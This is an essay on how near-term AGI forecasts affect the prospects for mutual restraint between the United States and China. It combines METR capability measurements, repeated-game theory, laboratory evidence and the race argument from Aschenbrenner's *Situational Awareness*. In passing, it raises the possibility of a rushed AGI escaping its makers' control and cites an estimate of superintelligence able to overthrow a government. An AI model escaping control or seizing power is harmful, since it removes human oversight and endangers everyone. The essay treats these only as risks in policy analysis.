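# Short AGI Timelines and Restraint Between the United States and China

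## The belief that AGI is near, and how rivals restrain each other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work about as well as people can. The United States and China lead the effort to build it, and many people in AI companies and in government expect it within a few years. Under various proposals, the two countries would slow down together. No court or police force could enforce a deal between them, so it would have to rely on reciprocal restraint. Each side would limit its AI development on condition that the other does, and could respond to cheating by dropping its own limits.

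Suppose Washington expects AGI in three years, and Beijing proposes that both countries cap their largest training runs. A side that keeps the cap can count on the other's good behaviour for a decade or more, but most of that reward falls after year three. If Washington also thinks AGI will settle the contest between them, it has little reason to give up anything now for good behaviour in year ten. It has some reason to cheat early, and it can infer that Beijing, with the same forecast, does too.

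The strength of this argument depends on how good the forecast is, what kind of game the two sides are playing, and what they think will happen once AGI exists.

### How soon

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI arrives, and a short timeline puts it within about five years. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and greatly exceeds people in almost every domain. Timelines make most sense as probability distributions, since a forecaster whose median is 2040 can still see a real chance that AGI arrives by 2028.

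People who forecast AGI do not agree on what it is. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records several definitions offered there. One speaker described AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another meant a system that could "automate the process of automation", that is, speed up AI research itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, uses a stricter definition, under which an AGI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

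The measurement that forecasters cite most is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measurement, which stood at about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold rise each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach about seven working weeks in late 2027 and pass a full working year before the end of 2028.

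METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are doubling looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

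It is less clear how well the horizons reflect ordinary work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's reports of their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The chart is therefore good evidence of fast progress on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence for any particular AGI date.

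Several forecasters nonetheless moved their dates earlier in November 2026, largely because of one document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the gain to AI doing research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined above, would come before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Less than three months earlier, the chance of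 a speed-up this large was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same week. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's results in mathematics did much to persuade Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models do best, where problems are well scoped and can be solved by persistence and by combining known ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, estimates a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence able to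 overthrow the government within a year.

These forecasts rely on some of the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR assessment as their biggest single influence, and Patel cites it too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment. Because both forecasts rely on this redacted assessment, they should count for less than two independent ones.

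Other forecasters expect AGI to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published on November 27, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put that chance above 50%.

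The latest predicted date for AGI is 2050. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, Lee (2026) reports this as the median from an April and May 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions). But the survey used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review, which predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it.

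Track records favour the shorter timelines, up to a point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of AGI around 2050, though 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts that run for decades. Individual forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the guess much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the January guess, although METR had by then moved to a harder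 set of tasks, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable.

For a government, the chance that AGI arrives early may matter more than the median forecast. Erdil is the sceptic in that conversation, yet his view still leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of AI that surpasses any human expert before 2029. An official can therefore worry about the next three years without agreeing with Kokotajlo. Such forecasts now reach officials through their own trade press, including *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) on the government technology site Nextgov.

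### Restraint without an enforcer

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to show why two rivals might fail to hold back even when both would gain by doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it to AI with the payoffs below, where A's payoff comes first in each pair. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
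| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this to describe how advocates of racing see the situation, but they reject it.

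The result changes if the two sides play repeatedly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two computer tournaments in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first drew 14 entries and the second 62. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so it never cheats first, answers cheating at once, and resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it drew so many opponents into long runs of cooperation.

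According to Axelrod, this works only if the future matters enough, a condition he called the shadow of the future. Let *w* be the weight of the next round relative to the present one, so that a payoff two rounds away is multiplied by *w*². Against tit for tat, a side that always races gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, while steady restraint would give it 3 each time. Racing therefore gains it 1 now and loses it 1 in every later round. Those losses add up to *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, or *w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 1 only if *w* is at least one half. Below that, the immediate gain exceeds the later losses, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters racing.

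*w* can be small because a player cares less about later payoffs or because the players may not meet again. Axelrod's later tournament modeled the chance of not meeting again by giving each move about a 0.35% chance of being the last. For a government that expects AGI to end the rivalry soon, the chance of the game stopping is much higher, and in that respect the expected date acts like a high discount rate.

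Axelrod's best-known historical case shows that the mechanism needs little goodwill. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units that faced each other for weeks stopped shooting to kill, each on the understanding that the other would do the same. They had no treaty, and their commanders opposed the practice, but the soldiers expected to face the same enemy the next day. They also knew at once when the other side broke the truce, which rivals in AI may not be able to do.

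Racing alone may not be a side's best outcome, although the argument so far has assumed it is. If a rushed AGI could escape its makers' control, a country that races while its rival holds back takes on a danger it could have avoided, and it may prefer mutual restraint even to a clear win. The game is then a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) in which hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can run off after a hare.

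| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B, holding back if B holds back and racing if B races. A therefore needs confidence that B will hold back, but it does not strictly need a long future. With these illustrative numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will do so. If A's estimate fell from 70% to 60%, it would switch from holding back to racing, even though neither side's preferences had changed.

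Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a similar view. They argue that racing harms even the likely winner, though it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a short timeline removes the later rounds that made restraint worthwhile, but in the stag hunt it does harm only if it makes one side doubt the other. That could easily happen, since a country that believes AGI is three years away may assume that its rival is about to race.

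### Soon, sudden and final

People who expect AGI in three years often also believe that it will come suddenly, with AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, and that whoever gets there first wins for good. Only the three-year forecast is about when AGI will come, and a person can accept it without holding the other two beliefs.

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI feeds back into AI research, updated strongly towards AI soon automating its own research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). An explosion requires better AI to supply more research labour, that labour to increase total research effort, and that effort to produce still better AI, all strongly enough for the loop to speed up on a fixed stock of computing power. The recent doubling of pace is evidence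 that the first link is strong. The second is more doubtful, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could still limit them later.

The belief in a final victory needs its own argument. Such a victory is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Advocates of racing reason that AGI would automate most labour, enormously speeding up the economy and technology, and that military superiority would follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. METR's time horizons have no bearing on that question, because they measure how fast models improve, not how long one country's lead would last or what the country could do with it.

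Washington's view of the bargain over year ten depends on which of these it believes. If it expects AGI in 2029, but also expects Beijing to follow some months later and the effects to spread over years, then it will still have to deal with China in year ten and still has reason to make concessions in return for Chinese good behaviour. Sudden progress makes the bargain harder to keep, because a cheat could pull far ahead before the other side responded. But Washington has no reason to consider year ten only if it believes that one side's victory will be final.

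This is partly why people who expect AGI at about the same time can want opposite policies, and why people can favour the same policy despite expecting AGI at very different times. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about the next three years, but Patel found that they agree the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

There are three competing views on what a near AGI means for restraint between the United States and China. The first is that short timelines make restraint futile, because neither country will give up a lasting victory for goodwill it will never benefit from. The second is that short timelines make restraint urgent, because a race would leave too little time to make AGI safe for anyone, including the winner. The third is that the rivalry will not end soon, so the two countries will still be responding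 to each other's conduct long after the first AGI is running.

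## How an expected arrival date acts like a discount rate

A forecast that AGI is near lowers *w*, the weight of the next round in Axelrod's theory. Simple algebra shows by how much, and gives a rough limit on how long cheating can go unanswered before a deal stops being worth keeping.

### From a forecast to a rate

If a government discounts the future at a constant rate *r*, a payoff *t* years away counts for e^(−*rt*) of the same payoff today. Suppose that AGI will end the rivalry when it arrives, and that its hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it arrives given that it hasn't yet, is constant. The expected wait is 1/λ years, so λ is 1/3 if a government expects AGI in three years and 1/20 if it expects AGI in twenty. The chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

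A reward for good behaviour in year *t* is worth something only if the rivalry is still going on by then. Its value today is therefore the payoff times both factors, and

e^(−*rt*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^(−(*r*+λ)*t*).

So the hazard rate adds to the discount rate. Expecting AGI in three years has the same effect on later payoffs as adding 33 percentage points to the annual discount rate, while expecting it in twenty years is like adding 5 points. With no other discounting, a reward ten years away keeps 61% of its value under the twenty-year forecast and less than 4% under the three-year one.

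Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and each will race permanently once it catches the other racing. Let *R* be a country's yearly payoff while both hold back, *T* its payoff while it cheats and the other still holds back, and *P* its payoff when both race. The detection lag, *L*, is the time between a breach and the other side's response. A country that keeps the deal gets *R* a year for as long as the rivalry lasts, which is worth *R*/(*r*+λ) today. A country that cheats gets *T* during the lag and *P* afterwards, which is worth

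[*T*(1 − e^(−(*r*+λ)*L*)) + *P*e^(−(*r*+λ)*L*)] / (*r*+λ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−(*r*+λ)*L*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) derived an equivalent condition for international agreements in general, using *r* instead of *r* + λ. If the lag lasts exactly one round, the left side is Axelrod's *w*, and the earlier payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 again give a threshold of one half.

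The table shows the longest lag that a deal can tolerate when *r* = 0, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1.

| Yearly payoff from undetected cheating | AGI expected in 3 years | AGI expected in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| ***T* = 5** | 2.1 years | 13.9 years |
| ***T* = 20** | 4 months | 2.2 years |

With *T* = 5, the right side of the condition is 2/4, so the deal survives until e^(−λ*L*) falls to one half. With *T* = 20, the right side is 17/19, so a much smaller fall ends the deal. The longest tolerable lag is a fixed share of the expected wait, 69% when *T* = 5 (top row) and 11% when *T* = 20 (bottom row). Raising the temptation from 5 to 20 shortens that lag about as much as bringing AGI forward from twenty years to three. The condition does not show whether real inspectors and intelligence agencies could work within such lags.

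The forecast matters less if governments already discount heavily. Fearon notes that elections, unstable governments and domestic pressure to renege can all shorten a leader's horizon. If these add up to a discount rate of 25% a year, the lag a deal can tolerate with *T* = 5 is 2.3 years under the twenty-year forecast and 1.2 years under the three-year one. The nearer date then cuts the lag by about half, compared with 85% before. Someone who thinks neither government can keep a promise past the next change of leader has less reason to blame AGI forecasts for the failure of a deal.

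### A known date

Under a constant hazard rate, the two countries never reach a round they know is the last. The expected wait for AGI stays the same however long they have already waited, and there is always some chance of a later round in which to punish cheating. But if both countries know that AGI will arrive on a given day and end the rivalry, neither can punish what the other does in the last round, so both race in it. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens, neither can use it to punish cheating in the round before, so they race then too. Repeating this reasoning, called backward induction, leads to the conclusion that both race from the first round, even if the end date is twenty years away.

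Fearon gives this result little practical weight because small changes to the game can undo it. One such change is to remove the players' shared certainty about when the last round will be. AGI forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, which is far from shared certainty.

Forecasts of AGI's arrival don't imply a constant hazard rate either. Someone who puts most of the probability on 2028 and 2029 thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in a given month of 2028 than in a given month of 2026. If both sides can see that the hazard will be too high for the condition above to hold from mid-2028 on, they will both race from then on. A country that cheats less than one detection lag before that date loses nothing when the other side finds out, since the other side will already be racing by then. That brings the start of the race forward by one lag, and the same argument then applies to the new date. A confident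 forecast that both sides share can therefore harm a deal more than a vague one with the same average date.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Economists have tested both halves of this theory on people playing for money. Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computers and never played two games with the same partner. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, depending on the treatment. In the other sessions, the players knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the die games.

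Once players had some practice, they cooperated just over 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters. To show the effect of a known end date, this table compares the share of players who cooperated in each round of games with a fixed number of rounds and games with a random end but the same expected length.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
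|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-in-four chance of another round** | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the last round of the fixed game, players cooperated about as rarely as in a game played only once. Their cooperation rate had also started lower, which suggests that some of them anticipated the end. But cooperation did not unravel completely, although backward induction predicts that it should.

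Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. With a one-round lag, the ratio (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) was 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. A continuation chance of one half was therefore just too low to support steady cooperation under the first set and just high enough under the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. The threshold mattered, but even where the theory allowed steady cooperation, at least one player defected in about four rounds in five.

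A larger body of data shows that players respond more to the chance of continuing once they have had practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chances. For one typical set of payoffs, they estimated that as the chance of continuing rose from about 10% to about 90%, cooperation in the opening round rose from 49% to 62% in players' first game. By their fifteenth game, it rose from 20% to 81%.

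The United States and China will not get fifteen attempts at AGI. Their governments have analysts and decades of arms control to learn from, so students playing their first game are a poor comparison. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that leaders respond to the shadow of the future as sharply as the formula implies. A nearer arrival date might therefore weaken restraint less than calculated, and a more distant one might support it less.

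In the pooled data, even in games where steady cooperation could hold, only about half of the players opened by cooperating in their seventh game. Where cooperation was "risk dominant", 56% did so, against 16% in the rest. Cooperation is risk dominant when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate conditionally or to defect every time. This depends on *S*, the payoff from holding back while the other side races, which the lag condition leaves out.

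For the deal above, with *T* = 5 and AGI expected in three years, the even-odds test shortens the longest tolerable lag from 2.1 years to 1.5 if *S* = 0. If holding back alone is a catastrophe, say *S* = −10, the limit falls to about five months. A deal that looks safe in theory can therefore fail if each side seriously doubts the other and fears being left behind.

### What arrival itself pays

In Dal Bó's laboratory games, a die roll determined when play ended, and the players got nothing for the ending itself. AGI's arrival, however, may bring the biggest prize or the worst disaster of the whole rivalry. A nearer expected date therefore not only shrinks the value of later payoffs, as discounting does, but also brings that prize or disaster closer.

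*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, includes both effects in its model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Holding back here means keeping to the baseline pace, not halting development.

| Symbol | Meaning |
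|---|---|
| *A* | payoff to the country that develops AGI first |
| *B* | payoff to the other country |
| *c* | cost to both countries when AGI arrives, if either has accelerated |
| *x* | chance that a country holding back still gets AGI first against one that accelerates (less than one half) |
| *p* | chance that AGI does **not** arrive in a given round |
| *C* | return to each country, in a round without AGI, if both hold back |
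| *D* | the same if both accelerate |
| *F* | the same for a country that accelerates alone |
| *E* | the same for a country that holds back alone |

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from one half to 1 − *x*. In a single round that is certain to bring AGI, it therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Like the stag hunt, this game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing.

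In the repeated version, the countries collect their interim returns each round until AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues start with the case in which each country picks one pace and sticks to it, so nobody retaliates. Mutual restraint is then stable if

*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*).

The left side is what a country gains each round by holding back with its rival instead of accelerating alone. The last bracket is its net gain, when AGI arrives, from having accelerated. The two countries expect *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds without AGI, so the condition holds if the gain from holding back, added up over those rounds, outweighs the net gain at the end.

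Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second and *x* is 0.3, so that (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 20. Let the shared cost be 10 and *C* − *F* be 2. Accelerating is then worth a net 10 when AGI arrives, while holding back is worth 2 in every round before that. Holding back is worth more only if the expected number of rounds without AGI is above five, which means an expected wait of more than six rounds, counting the one in which AGI arrives. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for restraint in the same way as a high discount rate.

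If the shared cost is instead 30 and *C* − *F* is −2, accelerating alone yields 2 more in every ordinary round but loses a net 10 on arrival. Restraint then holds only if the expected wait is *less* than six rounds. With a longer wait, the expected gains from racing in ordinary rounds add up to more than the loss on arrival.

| | Holding back pays more before AGI (*C* − *F* = 2) | Racing pays more before AGI (*C* − *F* = −2) |
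|---|---|---|
| **Prize outweighs harm (*c* = 10)** | stable if the wait is above 6 rounds | never stable |
| **Harm outweighs prize (*c* = 30)** | always stable | stable if the wait is below 6 rounds |

The timeline decides the outcome only where the incentives before AGI and at its arrival conflict. A shorter wait then gives more weight to the incentive at arrival, whether that favours restraint or acceleration. Two officials can agree that AGI is three years away and disagree about restraint because one expects *c* to be 10 and the other expects it to be 30. Calling mutual restraint "stable" means only that neither country wants to leave it once both are there. In every version of the model that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

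Retaliation makes restraint easier. If one country's acceleration leads both to accelerate for good, mutual restraint is stable when

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

A country that cheats now has the better chance of winning only if AGI arrives in the single round before its rival responds, which is why 1 − *p* multiplies the prize. The shared cost is certain to come eventually, because at least one country will be accelerating whenever AGI arrives. With *c* = 10 and *C* − *F* = 2 as before, and with *D* equal to *F*, the expected wait for AGI needed to sustain restraint falls from six rounds to fewer than two. But a round in this version lasts as long as the detection lag, so if a breach would go unnoticed for two years, the wait needed can still be more than three years.

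As *p* approaches zero, retaliation stops helping, and the condition becomes *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the same as in a single round. When AGI is very unlikely in any given round, restraint can hold as long as *C* > *D*.

Retaliation also requires a victim who can still retaliate. Fearon makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that seizes power by breaking a power-sharing deal can destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, so the threat of tit for tat does little to deter it. An AGI that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage would put the loser in the same position. A smaller lead would leave the loser with ways to retaliate that the model does not include.

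Abraham and colleagues list several other simplifications, two of which are important here. First, the model holds *p* fixed, but AGI may become more likely each round as knowledge accumulates, which would bring back the unravelling described above whenever the prize outweighs the harm. Second, *p* is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, so restraint in the model makes AGI safer without delaying it. Many slowdown proposals are meant to delay AGI. A deal that did so would lower the hazard rate and give both sides more time to reward and punish each other.

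The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks, rewards and odds. If Washington expects AGI in three rounds and Beijing expects it in twenty, each will judge the deal by its own forecast, and restraint lasts only if both choose to keep the deal. Washington would break the deal in the top left cell of the table, and Beijing would break it in the bottom right cell. So different forecasts can prevent restraint even where a shared forecast, early or late, would have supported it.

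The model includes no action other than speeding up. Another RAND paper, Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), includes sabotage. In Root's single-round game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

### Agreeing on the terms

Two countries have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. A cap on training runs could be high or low, and could count existing data centres or only new ones, and each version would suit one side better. Fearon's main argument is that a long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but harder to agree on. Each side will have to live with the terms for longer, so better terms are worth more and both sides have more reason to hold out for them.

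Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition between two possible deals. Both sides are worse off without an agreement, but each holds out until one concedes. The expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In one of Fearon's examples, where leaders discount by 10% a year, the two sides take about a year on average to settle in the equilibrium with the most delay. If AGI is the only reason to discount, the average delay in the same example is two years when AGI is twenty years away and less than four months when it is three years away.

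Faster bargaining is an advantage of short timelines, but a limited one. Haggling takes a tenth of the expected wait in both cases, so negotiators hurry only in proportion to the time they have. They also have no reason to bargain seriously unless they think the deal will be enforceable. Fearon expects governments that don't think so to discuss inspection, sign vague statements or not negotiate at all. A near date for AGI can therefore produce a quick deal if cheating is easy to catch, but it can lead to empty talks otherwise.

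The Cold War offers some support. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles, and negotiators then focused on which missiles to count and how many to allow.

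Fearon doubts that detection was the main obstacle even before satellites. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Holding out made sense to someone who expected the rivalry to last for decades. An American official who expects AGI in 2029 cannot plan on exhausting the Chinese economy first, but might hold out in the hope of winning the race to AGI. Fearon's model does not include that possibility.

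Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several deadlines pass. Fearon's explanation is that declared deadlines do little unless the parties believe in them. Nobody can postpone the arrival of AGI the way Congress extended the Uruguay Round deadline. But because nobody knows the arrival date, each side can tell itself that there is time for another round of talks.

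A short horizon can also encourage cooperation directly. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein asks why established powers so often cooperate with rising ones that may later threaten them. He argues, as summarised in the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, that leaders who discount the future heavily tend to pursue short-term gains and ignore long-term shifts in power. His cases include the rise of Bismarck's Germany, Britain's dealings with the rising United States, and the early Cold War.

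According to The Page 99 Test (2017), Britain in the 1920s was too absorbed in its immediate economic troubles to deal with a possible German threat. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, took a longer view and saw that early aggression would damage Germany's later goals. Britain's short-term focus and Germany's long-term one led the two countries to cooperate more than one might expect.

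In *The Persistence of Great Power Politics*, Edelstein sees the same combination in relations between the United States and China after the Cold War. The essay describes Washington as preoccupied with other short-term threats and Beijing as content to bide its time. Cooperation declined as China became more assertive in the South China Sea and Americans began to worry about its long-term intentions.

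This evidence is suggestive but hard to test. Albert Wolf, who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute, objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a measure, it is easy to infer a short horizon from the same cooperation that the horizon is supposed to explain. In a 2018 interview about the book for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading*, Edelstein left open whether horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. If they belong to leaders, a belief about AGI that is common among officials could have little effect on a president who does not share it.

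Edelstein's cases and Axelrod's theory are compatible because they differ in when the benefits and drawbacks of cooperation arrive. In Edelstein's cases, cooperation brought immediate gains and the danger from the rising power was decades away, so heavy discounting favoured cooperation. In the bargain over AI, each side gives something up now by holding back and gets most of the reward later, so heavy discounting works against cooperation. A short AGI timeline also moves the dangers from the rival and from AGI itself into the next few years, where even an impatient leader will notice them.

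## The case that short timelines make restraint with China futile

A leader who sees those dangers may also see the advantage AGI could give their country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based an argument on that advantage in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he expected AGI in about 2027.

On this view, AGI is a few years away and will soon lead to superintelligence. The first country to get there will gain a permanent military advantage, and if AI is improving fast enough by then, a lead of a few months may be decisive. A country that broke a promise to hold back could therefore win before its rival responded. Both governments can see this, so neither can trust the other's promise, and a government that keeps its own only makes itself more likely to lose.

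Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's list of those that came true, which includes AI spending on the scale of the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that beats people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. He now forecasts superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). His record supports the claim that AGI is near, but it has little bearing on whether a lead would last or a treaty would fail.

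### What a lead could buy

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligent researchers could do decades of weapons development in a few years, a country one to three years ahead in AI might have a similar advantage. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, a lead of months could be enough.

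Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could still disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, attacking them with swarms of tiny drones, and building thousands of missile interceptors. This is extrapolation, and much of the argument depends on it. If even a few Chinese missiles were likely to survive, an American lead would be valuable but not final, and Beijing could still punish Washington in year ten. RAND researchers make a similar distinction in economics between an early AGI lead that reinforces itself and one that is only a head start.

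### Fear and ambition

A government that doubts AGI is coming won't give up much to restrain it. Aschenbrenner argues that a government that believes in AGI enough to fear it will also believe that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a lag of months could become permanent. The two governments would then never reach a point where they both wanted a treaty and could trust each other to keep it.

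Cold War arms control gives little reason to think a deal on AI would hold. The cuts of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly rushing to build more. If both had disarmed almost completely, a superpower that did so could have overwhelmed the other. Aschenbrenner expects a deal on AI to resemble near-total disarmament, because the technology is changing fast and a small lead could bring a large advantage.

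But a government that believes AGI is powerful enough to win the rivalry also has reason to believe that racing to build it is dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the same assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It concludes that a race would be extremely dangerous because it would make war between the great powers more likely, increase the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and undermine liberal democracy. The paper therefore treats the situation as a "trust dilemma", the stag hunt described earlier.

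In Abraham and colleagues' model, a stronger belief in AGI can raise both the benefit of coming first and the shared harm from racing, and restraint depends on which rises more. A government that expects to control its AGI will probably behave as Aschenbrenner predicts, but it has much less to gain by racing if it expects to lose control.

The evidence on how people who expect AGI soon behave is mixed. Kokotajlo, who according to Patel expects superintelligence in 2027, thinks the United States should stop antagonising China if a treaty will be needed. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, as Parekh recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). So people can believe in short timelines without favouring a race. But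 none of these people is responsible for a country's security, and Aschenbrenner's claim is about governments. By Parekh's account, the US and Chinese governments both declined the proposal. That fits Aschenbrenner's prediction, but they may also have declined because they do not yet expect AGI soon.

### Winning first and bargaining later

Aschenbrenner wants a deal with China, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. A two-year lead would let American developers spend, say, six months of it on safety, while a two-month lead would leave them no margin. Once Beijing saw that it could not catch up, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules for its safe use.

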